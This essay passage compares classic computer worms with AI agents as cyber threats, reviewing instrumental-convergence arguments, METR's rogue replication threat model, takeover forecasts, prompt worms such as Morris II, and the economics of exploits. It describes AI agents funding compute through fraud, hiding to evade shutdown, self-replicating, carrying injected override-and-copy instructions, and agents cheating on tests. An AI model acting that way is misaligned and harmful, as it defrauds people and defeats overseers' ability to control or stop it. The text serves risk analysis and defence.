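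Tarsney admits that his result often predicts little. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option gives more power in his sense. Convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Both philosophers also treat an AI's goals as a random draw, although developers train their systems for particular purposes and may succeed.

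### How far an AI would go

Even an AI that seeks some power need not seek enough to cause a catastrophe. This is Thorstad's main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He wants money, which would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish the fourth premise, one has to show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't usually try to wipe out every rival.

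Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who modelled an agent moving between states that each carry a reward. In one example, the agent can enter either of two rooms, where it can keep moving, or shut itself down, after which nothing changes. They take any assignment of rewards and shuffle it among the states in every possible way. Entering a room is the best choice in at least as many of the shuffled versions as shutting down is, because a room gives the agent more chances of reaching a state with a high reward.

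Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there and stay. We could then make AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland, and nobody believes that would work. A sensible agent would presumably see that counting sheep forever is much like being off. But if the number of states matters so little, we can't predict whether agents will avoid shutdown by counting them either. The theorem itself is sound, but I find it hard to see a good way to defend it against this objection as a prediction about real systems.

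Thorstad also doubts the examples of AI systems that learn the wrong goal. In one, an agent rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. No known case comes close to the indifference that a catastrophe would require, and many involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

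That answer shows that the model understood what people want, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do under pressure to finish a task. The agents that cheated on METR's tests probably understood the rules too.

The case for convergence therefore supports the fairly modest claim that an agent with a long or open-ended task will often have some reason to get round obstacles, including attempts to stop it. A worm has no such reason, so the two differ in kind. The philosophical arguments don't settle how much harm this difference leads to.

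### METR's rogue replication model

An AI with a reason to gather resources still needs a way to get them. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, describes how AI agents might do this without human help.

The scenario begins with an agent that nobody controls. A developer might publish a model's weights, or a thief might steal them, and someone might then deliberately release an agent or lose control of one.

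The agent next has to earn money and turn it into computing power. METR's example is email fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask a company for payment. Agents that captured 5% of that business could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could not legally buy chips in their own name, but might buy them through shell companies.

As the agents multiply, they have to avoid shutdown. They could divide themselves among many hidden groups of computers, so that the authorities would have to find every group. They could do large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, only once their population was large and hard to remove.

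The model puts the threshold for a large population at about 10,000 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, or the equivalent in other chips. At roughly $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million. Income limits this kind of growth, whereas a scanning worm takes over its victims' machines for free. If each chip earned enough to buy another every three months, ten chips would become 10,000 in two and a half years.

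METR found no decisive barrier to any of these steps, but the people who wrote the model disagreed about how likely agents were to reach the threshold. Agents might fall short because, for instance, criminals using the same AI would compete for the same victims and companies would get better at spotting the fraud.

METR did not make this threat model a priority, and there are good reasons for that even if every step in it is possible. Suppliers could probably keep rogue agents from using most of the world's chips, increasingly so over time. Agents that could only copy themselves and cover their own costs would also need much greater abilities, far more resources or a place in something like a military system before they could pose a takeover threat. By late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described work on the near-term risk of losing control across the AI industry, on AI that automates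 AI research, and on how well automated monitors can watch what AI systems do.

Some of the steps look easier now than they did in 2024. Guan and colleagues' prototype ran its model on captured machines, and if Anthropic's warning about household devices proves right, the need for expensive chips will be less of an obstacle. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so an agent's first set of weights may not be hard to get. But this doesn't show that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars without anyone tracing the money.

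### Danger without replication

An AI that works inside the company that made it already has the chips and electricity that METR's rogue agents would have to steal or buy. The company may also let it write software, run experiments and help train the next model. If the AI worked against the company's wishes, it could use that access without copying itself elsewhere. METR's 2026 research on unauthorised AI activity within AI companies concerns this possibility.

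The equation for a scanning worm does not describe such a case. No machines outside the company would be infected, and blocking suspicious traffic at the edge of its network would do no good. However, the company owns every machine involved and can switch them all off, which nobody could do with Code Red. That helps only if somebody notices the problem, believes it is real and is willing to stop valuable work.

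Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could have abilities that left people with very little chance of controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also thinks the leading companies' security is too weak, so if one of them built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that the system would leak or someone would steal it.

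### The claim that AI could take over

The estimates of how bad this could get far exceed any harm worms have caused. Christiano opened the 2026 Hinton Lectures, an annual series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they didn't, he said, humans would no longer decide their own future.

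He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over three years if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He told Patel the chance was nearer 10% than 1% for the next year, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. These estimates are consistent, since a steady risk of about 21% a year comes to 50% over three years. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

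Christiano knows the field extremely well and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so his alarm deserves attention. But his figures are personal judgements, because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. They also depend heavily on how soon AI becomes far more capable than people. Someone who expects that to take decades could agree with everything he says about the dangers of superintelligence and still give a much lower figure for the next three years.

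### Whether institutions would slow it down

Kapoor and colleagues dispute that a powerful enough AI would quickly transform society by itself. They expect AI to keep improving fast and consider it transformative, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

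They also question how capable AI is at work whose success is hard to check. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote on open-ended problems. Taking over a country would be an extremely open-ended task, so if this weakness lasts, it would be a reason to lower Christiano's estimates.

The argument about institutions works better for some dangers than for others. A hospital has to decide to adopt an AI system, buy it and train its staff, and each step takes time. Slammer spread without its victims choosing to adopt anything. When software breaks in, slow institutions are a problem for the defenders, who take months to install a patch. But an AI with the goal of lasting control would also need people to keep power stations running, make payments and follow orders, at least until machines could do all of that, and those people could refuse.

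Christiano would presumably answer that an AI could win some of them over and confuse the rest. He also described a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, leaving institutions little time to react. He proposes slowing down now, by "not training bigger, smarter models", until governments and companies have the means to slow down later.

Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, and they regard efforts to make AI systems do what people intend as one defence among many. A hospital with a working backup of its patient records can restore them whether a simple worm or an intelligent agent encrypted the originals.

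## The view that the two threats are merging

Both of these views compare a simple program that spreads fast with a more intelligent one that adapts. A third view is that attackers will soon be able to build one program that does both, and that it may become hard to say whether an outbreak is a worm or an AI agent.

### Scale and tailoring

For decades an attacker could either reach many victims or tailor the attack to each one. A skilled team could study one company for weeks and find a way in that would fail anywhere else. It then had to start again on the next company, so it made sense to attack only victims worth a lot of money. A worm needed skilled work only once, but it could enter only machines with the flaw it was written to exploit.

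Guan and colleagues describe this trade-off and argue that AI worms "collapse" it. Page (2026) points out in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that the group's prototype makes choices that human hackers have traditionally made. In tests, the prototype copied itself to about 62% of a small network that the researchers had seeded with common weaknesses.

To see how the cost per victim could change, suppose a region has 10,000 small firms that would each pay $2,000 to get their files back.

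For example, a simple worm might cost $100,000 to write and work on the 2% of 10,000 firms that have a certain flaw. That is $500 for each of its 200 victims, which is less than the ransom, so the attacker makes a profit. A skilled team spends $20,000 on each firm it attacks and gets into half of them. Each victim costs the team $40,000, far more than the ransom, so it leaves small firms alone. An AI worm costs $300,000 to build and gets into 30% of the 10,000 firms by tailoring its attack to each one. That is $100 for each of its 3,000 victims, which makes it profitable to attack even firms too small to interest the team.

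Guan and colleagues stress that an AI worm running on captured machines, like earlier worms, adds victims at no cost to its owner. In the example, though, renting computing at $15 per firm would raise the attacker's cost to only $150 per victim. The bigger advantage of stolen computing may be that no supplier can cut it off.

The result depends much more on the 30%. If the AI worm could enter only the same 2% of firms as the simple worm, each victim would cost $1,500, three times as much as before. Tailoring saves money only if the remaining firms have other flaws that the model can find and use. The test network doesn't show how many ordinary firms have such flaws, because the researchers chose its weaknesses.

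The trade-off was never absolute, either. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, spread to many machines, but its makers had tailored its payload to particular industrial equipment. The tailoring took a great deal of expert work in advance and suited only one kind of target. The new claim is that tailoring could become easy enough to repeat for every victim.

Anthropic's warning about household devices concerns a similar combination. The research behind it, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), describes a worm that would carry its model's weights as part of the malware. Zhou and Freeman think it might spread slowly but could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. In their tests, a model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to thirty billion weights could do many of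 the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in sequence.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter. He expects the internet to become something like an ecology of attacking and defending agents, some of them living on stolen machines beyond human control. People might then have to release their own agents to act as white blood cells. An earlier issue, Import AI (2025), had suggested that self-replicating AI malware would need to live as a parasite because language models are so large, and Guan and colleagues built a prototype that did so eight months later. But an ecology would also require such worms to survive for a long time while people hunted them, and the researchers deliberately gave their prototype no means of hiding.

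### Weights, personalities and text

The most demanding way for an AI system to spread is to copy the model's weights. For a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, that means moving a terabyte.

An agent can also leave the weights where they are and copy only its "personality", the instructions and memory that distinguish it from other agents using the same model. The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax described this possibility in an early 2026 forum post, *Personality Self-Replicators*. The post is mainly about OpenClaw, a popular harness that anyone can download. The files that make one OpenClaw agent unique take up about 50 kilobytes.

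In the post's example, a woman tells her agent to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files to the server and starts the new agent. The two agents now have the same instructions and memory, though neither has copied a model or broken into anything. The example is harmless because she asked for the copy and can delete it. Unsupervised agents that could pay their own bills, perhaps by doing odd jobs or running scams, would be more worrying.

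eggsyntax expects such agents to resemble computer viruses more than an AI takeover. They might send spam, defraud people and use up computing power, which would be costly but would not threaten civilisation. Hosting companies could close their servers, model providers could refuse to serve them and payment companies could cut off their money. How well that would work is uncertain. Police from eight countries acted together against the malware Emotet in 2021, and within a year it was spreading again.

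These agents could also evolve. An agent can edit its own files, and if some edits make copies better at spreading, those copies will become more common. Unlike a germ, an agent could make such changes on purpose. But many evolutionary lines die out, and nobody yet knows how often a changed copy would do better than the original.

eggsyntax and others in the discussion of the post expect the copying of personalities and the copying of weights to merge into one threat as models improve. A company can cut off an agent that relies on its model, so once an agent can run a model of its own, perhaps an open-weight one, it would usually do better that way. Some agents would probably still travel light, because many machines can't run a large model. Guan and colleagues' prototype already spreads in both ways.

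When the discussion took place, open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, which gave the few companies with better models a good chance to intervene. Zhou and Freeman's results suggest that this advantage may not last long.

### Morris II and later prompt worms

The third thing that can replicate is a piece of text. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow an order hidden in an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the order includes repeating the text in the model's output, the text can spread.

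Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this in *Here Comes The AI Worm* with a prompt worm they called Morris II, after the worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when they write new emails. The attacker's message contains text meant to override the assistant's normal instructions, an order to reproduce that text, and a harmful task such as collecting private details from other emails. When the assistant later retrieves the message to help write an email, it may include both the private details and a copy of the text in that email. The recipient's assistant then stores the email.

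Nobody has to open an attachment or click a link. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application must store, retrieve and process the message automatically, and not every assistant does.

Cohen and colleagues ran their tests in a laboratory, on an assistant they had built, using 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. About one in five emails from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that writes 20 emails a day would infect four others a day if every recipient had a vulnerable assistant. If only one recipient in twenty had one, infecting a single new assistant would take five days. The number of vulnerable targets therefore matters much as it did for Slammer, although the attack doesn't rely on the usual kind of software flaw.

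A prompt worm has one obvious weakness because the same text must appear in both the model's input and its output. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks for similarities between the two. It caught every worm in their tests and raised a false alarm in 1.5% of harmless cases. A worm that still worked after a model reworded it would presumably be harder to catch this way.

Later researchers have extended the idea from email assistants to agents with more tools. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which a prompt spread among coding assistants through shared code repositories. *AgentWorm* (2026) presents an attack that passes from one OpenClaw agent to another and survives restarts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spread between different harnesses, in chains of up to three steps, with no human action. The paper also reports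 tests of whether the worm's text could survive summarising and paraphrasing.

These are researchers' demonstrations, and Morris II never spread uncontrolled through public email. In August 2026, *ASTELD*, a framework for classifying AI agents, still called the spread of prompts between agents understudied. It counted only one empirical analysis, which seems like an undercount given the experiments with OpenClaw and other harnesses.

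Prompt worms support the third view because the agent that reads a worm's text supplies the intelligence and tools. The text itself is as small as the simplest malware and has no goals or abilities of its own. An agent that follows a malicious prompt may run commands or send out private files, while a chatbot may only write something offensive. The same text could therefore do more harm as people give their agents better models and wider access.

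### People as the nearer danger

One can accept most of this and still think that human criminals are the immediate problem. Two outside experts argued this in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, commenting on an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Palisade had shown that AI agents could break into a chain of machines, copy their own weights and start working replicas.

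Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, said the agents had carried out fairly standard steps of a break-in. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at a business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and directed them to machines full of deliberate flaws. The experiment is therefore evidence of what agents can do when instructed, but it provides hardly any evidence about how they would act on their own.

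Watkins also thought a large model would be hard to move unnoticed. The weights in the experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size would probably stand out on a monitored company network. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks, and for now he ranked self-replication below ransomware and stolen passwords.

This seems right about the near future. There are already many criminals with an obvious motive, whereas a rogue agent needs both the ability to spread and a reason to do so against its operator's wishes. The scenario Halstead and Righetti model also doesn't require a disobedient AI.

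But the argument about size is weaker for small models than for the large ones Watkins had in mind. People may also release agents that they can't or don't want to recall. eggsyntax mentions a developer who wants to create and release self-replicating agents. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes a much more worried response to Palisade's results, that we are rapidly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

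### What later evidence could show

A rise in attacks that involve AI wouldn't do much to decide between these readings, because both predict it. The readings differ more on how the attacks will work and what will stop them.

If AI worms let attackers tailor attacks to each victim without giving up scale, investigators should find single outbreaks that entered different victims' systems through different flaws. Patching any one flaw would then do little to slow the spread. Small firms should also start to face attacks tailored to their systems, and some attacks should continue after every model provider has closed the attacker's accounts.

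If people using AI are the main danger, most attacks should look familiar but happen faster and more often. They should mainly serve identifiable criminals or governments, and many should stop when police arrest those responsible or a provider cuts off their access.

Some cases would fit both predictions. A gang might release an AI worm and collect the ransoms, which would show that worms and agents had merged but not that an AI had acted on its own. An agent that kept spreading after its operator tried to stop it would be better evidence of that, as would one that earned money and spent it on more computing without human direction.

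In October 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. The headline calls the agent rogue, but mining cryptocurrency is also a common way for criminals to make money from other people's computers. To classify the case, one would need to know who received the coins and whether that person could still switch the agent off.

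## How much of the damage from past worms came from their simplicity

Speed does not explain how much damage worms did. WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, cost far more than Slammer. Yet WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours, roughly 500 times as long as Slammer took, and NotPetya spread only inside networks that were already connected to each other.

### WannaCry

Both worms used an exploit called EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed by 2012 and used to spy for at least five years. It attacked an old Windows file-sharing system, needed no action by the user and gave the attacker the highest level of access. About 400 million computers were vulnerable before a patch existed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, and the Shadow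 Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

WannaCry began to spread four weeks later, on 12 May. Each infected computer searched its own network and random internet addresses for others with the flaw. The worm then encrypted the victim's files and demanded payment in bitcoin. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, including 90% of the systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica and many in England's National Health Service (NHS). The United States has charged three North Koreans with making it.

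A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, then stopped most of the damage by registering a web address, a string of gibberish that nobody owned. Each copy of the worm looked up that address before encrypting anything, and went no further if it found a live page there. Some encryption continued at a much slower rate, partly because firewalls kept some copies from reaching the page. It isn't clear why the makers had the worm check the address. Hutchins has suggested that the worm got out before they had finished it.

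The makers had no way to match a payment to a particular computer. Few victims paid, and the bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000.

The security company Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The worm's simplicity limited the damage in this case, since a more adaptable program might have detected that its copies were stopping and removed the check that triggered the kill switch.

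### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian state hackers known as Sandworm had started work on it the previous December, during Russia's conflict with Ukraine. They broke into the supplier of M.E.Doc, accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and released the worm through the software.

Once inside an organisation, the worm used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit to infect machines that lacked Microsoft's patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to patched ones, so a company that had patched almost all its computers could still lose most of them. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a disguise, because nobody could recover the encrypted files.

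NotPetya infected about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and perhaps 670,000 worldwide. A Ukrainian official said that a tenth of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack and that about half of those were beyond repair. The worm reached the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian office and nearly wiped all of the company's data. One essential server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before. The worm also hit many companies in Russia.

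NotPetya had no kill switch. It was limited mainly by its design, since unlike WannaCry it could not jump to unconnected networks. Halstead and Righetti think its makers could easily have removed that limit.

### The exploit as the hard part

Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to building worms like these is getting an elite exploit. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaws behind EternalBlue and writing the code to exploit them. Ransomware similar to the two worms' payloads now sells for about $1,000, and the other software their makers used was free.

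The figures for labour are less decisive. If between one and five people worked on EternalBlue for a year, it took 12 to 60 person-months. Halstead and Righetti guess that WannaCry took 3 to 25. In the middle of both ranges, the exploit took about three times as much work as the worm. That isn't an enormous difference, though the exploit also required rarer skills.

The timing is better evidence. In the data they use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009, and both appeared within eleven weeks of the leak. Another worm, EternalRocks, came out a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It carried no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down after it drew press attention. Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one, and those prices would collapse if many lone hackers could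 write them.

Building the rest of the worm was easier than developing the exploit, but still difficult. EternalBlue was free to download while many computers were still unpatched, yet no lone hacker is known to have used it for a worm as damaging as WannaCry. The state team behind WannaCry made numerous mistakes. Halstead and Righetti estimate an 8% chance that a professional hacker working alone could build such a worm in a year, even if they already had the exploit.

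WannaCry didn't need to be intelligent because experts at the NSA had already worked out how to break into Windows. The worm repeated their stolen method on every machine.

### Why simple worms were once common

Worms did not always need such a good exploit. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen of them appeared between 1999 and 2004, and many of those were apparently the work of lone hackers. Halstead and Righetti judge that only two of the thirteen used an elite exploit.

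The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 infected about 50 million computers, more than 200 times as many as WannaCry, although each victim had to open an email attachment. By one estimate, writing it took two weeks of one person's work. This period fits the first view best, because a simple program could reach millions of machines without years of expert work.

Microsoft responded to the outbreaks by introducing email filtering and a regular schedule of patches in 2003. The following year it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Later versions of Windows were harder to attack, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. An attacker today would probably have to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. One study estimated that the average work needed to write a piece of malware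 rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

Lack of skill only partly explains the decline. The criminals behind Conficker infected about ten million computers in 2008, but the worm attracted so much attention that they never used it for a major attack. Targeted theft also pays better. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. The second theft brought in up to 6,000 times as much as WannaCry.

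Simple worms became rare because computers got harder to break into and because capable attackers found better uses for their skills. The same ILOVEYOU worm that spread in 2000 would have infected far fewer machines in 2018.

### How reliable the damage estimates are

The estimates of $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya are rough. The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a study by the economist Matteo Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the losses that eight large firms reported, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared those firms' customers with similar companies the attack had not affected, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits.

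The $9.1 billion total could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to competitors or happened a few months later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. Adjusting for these omissions gives about $17 billion. Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm had cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. They calculated a cost per infected computer and scaled it up for richer countries, which gave only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

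The evidence on WannaCry is even weaker. One study put the cost to English hospitals and specialist clinics at about £6 million, while the health department's estimate for the NHS was £92 million. Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from the smaller figure to about $1 billion worldwide, but they have little confidence in their assumptions. If each WannaCry infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit.

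Damage estimates for the older worms are nearly useless. Estimates for the SoBig worm cited at one congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the highest estimates came from a security firm that kept its method secret and had a commercial reason to attract attention. As a result, nobody can say with confidence whether the simple worms of that period did more damage than the two worms of 2017.

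### What the GovAI study expects from AI

If the need for elite exploits is the main obstacle to damaging worms, an AI that can write those exploits could make such worms common again. Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate the extra damage, first with a risk model and then by asking other people.

The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each class i, it multiplies the chance that the class could build a data-damaging worm within a year by the chance that at least one member would release it if able. The result, pᵢ, is the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

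P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅),

and the expected damage from the first major attack is P multiplied by the damage such an attack would do.

The strongest states can build these worms but rarely want to release one. Halstead and Righetti put these states' ability at about 95% and their willingness at 3%, and multiplying the two gives a p of just under 3%. For professional hackers working alone, they put willingness at 85%, but the chance of being able to write an elite exploit at only 0.1% and the chance of being able to do the rest at 8%, so p is 0.007%.

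If AI raised the 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, the chance of an attack by a lone professional would be 1.7% a year. If AI also raised the chance of completing the rest of the worm from 8% to, say, 50%, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 11%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether an AI that writes exploits also helps with the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably would, since both tasks draw on general coding ability.

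The survey was run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Its respondents were cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered the second round in December 2025 and January 2026.

Survey respondents considered a hypothetical result called "Elite Exploit Uplift", in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Unless a question specified otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the models' weights and that the models had no safeguards.

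In the risk model, this ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When asked directly for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if the uplift occurred, the median expert said 41%, about three and a half times the chance without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the chance without it.

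Respondents also estimated the total damage from all such worms in 2026. The uplift raised the median expert's estimate from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible, because major worms had cost only around $1 billion a year on average since 2009. That is a good reason to give the increase more weight than the totals.

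A single worm could do much more than average damage. Halstead and Righetti put the worst case for the 2017 worms at around $100 billion. If WannaCry had had no kill switch, had attacked flaws with no patch and had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, it would have infected all 400 million vulnerable computers in about 13 more hours. At a constant cost per machine, the damage would have come to nearly $4 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject that figure because growth slows as a worm runs out of targets and defenders disconnect their machines, and because a company that has already shut down loses less from each further infection. The insurer Lloyd's modelled similar worms that infected tens of millions of computers and cost $85 billion to $193 billion.

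The survey also covered two alternatives to open weights for a model with these abilities. In the first, the company keeps the weights and trains the model to refuse requests for exploits. In the second, large software companies and vetted security researchers get the unrestricted model four months before its weights become public. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some expected skilled attackers to get around refusals or steal the weights. Others doubted that four months would be long enough to fix so many flaws.

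These results all come from a small, unrepresentative group. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had already commented on drafts of the study. Respondents could not discuss their answers with each other, and nobody can score forecasts about a hypothetical test result. The numbers are useful mostly for judging whether the added damage would be in the millions, billions or trillions.

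One set of forecasts is already out of date. In the study's summary, the median superforecaster expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, though a later chapter gives 2030 and 2032. At the time of the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 on the same flaws.

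Mythos also wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that needed no user action and gave full control of the machine. It did not count as elite only because too few computers run FreeBSD. When they wrote the study, Halstead and Righetti did not think the uplift had occurred, because Anthropic had not released Mythos publicly without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet their definition, and they now consider the survey's dates conservative.

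### What human attackers have done

The historical claim that simple programs do more harm than intelligent attackers looks much weaker when the comparison includes human attackers. They choose their targets and change their methods when they fail, and people who hold the second view fear that AI will do the same.

Some of the best-known human attacks did little damage measurable in dollars. The United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a worm with a tailored payload, to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Building the malware cost an estimated $3 million to $20 million, and the whole operation, including spies and tests on replica centrifuges, reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's uranium enrichment by several months, which mattered to the two governments for reasons other than economic damage.

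In an espionage operation discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers then broke further into only about a hundred companies and nine US government agencies. They stayed hidden for months by being selective, whereas a worm that spread to everything it could reach would have exposed them.

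Ordinary crime is a better comparison for financial losses. Victims reported $20.877 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the 2025 total. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams and $3 billion to criminals who used email to trick businesses into paying them.

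One year of reported fraud therefore cost victims more than WannaCry and NotPetya together, at about $11 billion. The difference is probably larger, because the FBI's figures cover only the incidents people report to it, according to CyberScoop. But money stolen by a fraudster still exists, whereas the work lost when a worm stops a port for a week benefits nobody. The fraud total also comes from a vast number of separate crimes, while NotPetya did most of its damage in a single attack.

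Ransomware victims filed more than 3,600 complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported losses of only $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each. Security Point Break (2026) relays the FBI's warning that many victims leave out the cost of repairs and lost business, which can greatly understate the damage. UnitedHealth put the cost of a 2024 ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare at about $3 billion, nearly a hundred times the FBI's total for all ransomware the following year. Human criminals carried out that attack against one company, and it probably cost more than WannaCry.

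### The CrowdStrike outage

Software can do damage on this scale without copying itself or coming from an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. CrowdStrike's software runs with very high privileges in Windows so that it can detect attacks, and the fault made computers crash, then crash again when they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

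Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million computers, about 37 times as many as WannaCry infected and nearly 13 times as many as NotPetya. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

CrowdStrike's own servers delivered every copy of the update, so nothing spread from one customer to another, and the company was trying to protect the machines it crashed. But as with WannaCry and NotPetya, many organisations depended on the same software, and the code had enough access to disable a whole computer. NotPetya and the SolarWinds attack also began with updates that customers had good reason to trust.

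### Whether the historical claim survives

The claim is true in a narrow sense, because worms that followed fixed instructions have cost billions of dollars and no AI agent acting on its own is known to have done comparable damage. Damage estimates are uncertain, but even the lowest one for NotPetya is high enough to support this. Still, we can't infer much from this record about how dangerous agents are, just as someone in 1905 couldn't have judged the danger of aeroplanes by comparing their death toll with that of horses.

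More broadly, simple programs do not do more harm than intelligent attackers. Fraudsters steal more money in a year than the two worst worms of 2017 cost, and experts made those worms possible by finding a way into Windows.

Simplicity did contribute, since no team of human hackers could have broken into 230,000 machines in seven hours. But NotPetya was more sophisticated than WannaCry and did perhaps ten times as much damage, on about three times as many computers. The difference came more from the payload and the choice of victims than from the code's simplicity.

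The record therefore only partly supports the first view. An AI that could write elite exploits would remove the need for skilled people, even if the worm were as unintelligent as WannaCry.

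## Whether an AI can spread as fast as a simple worm

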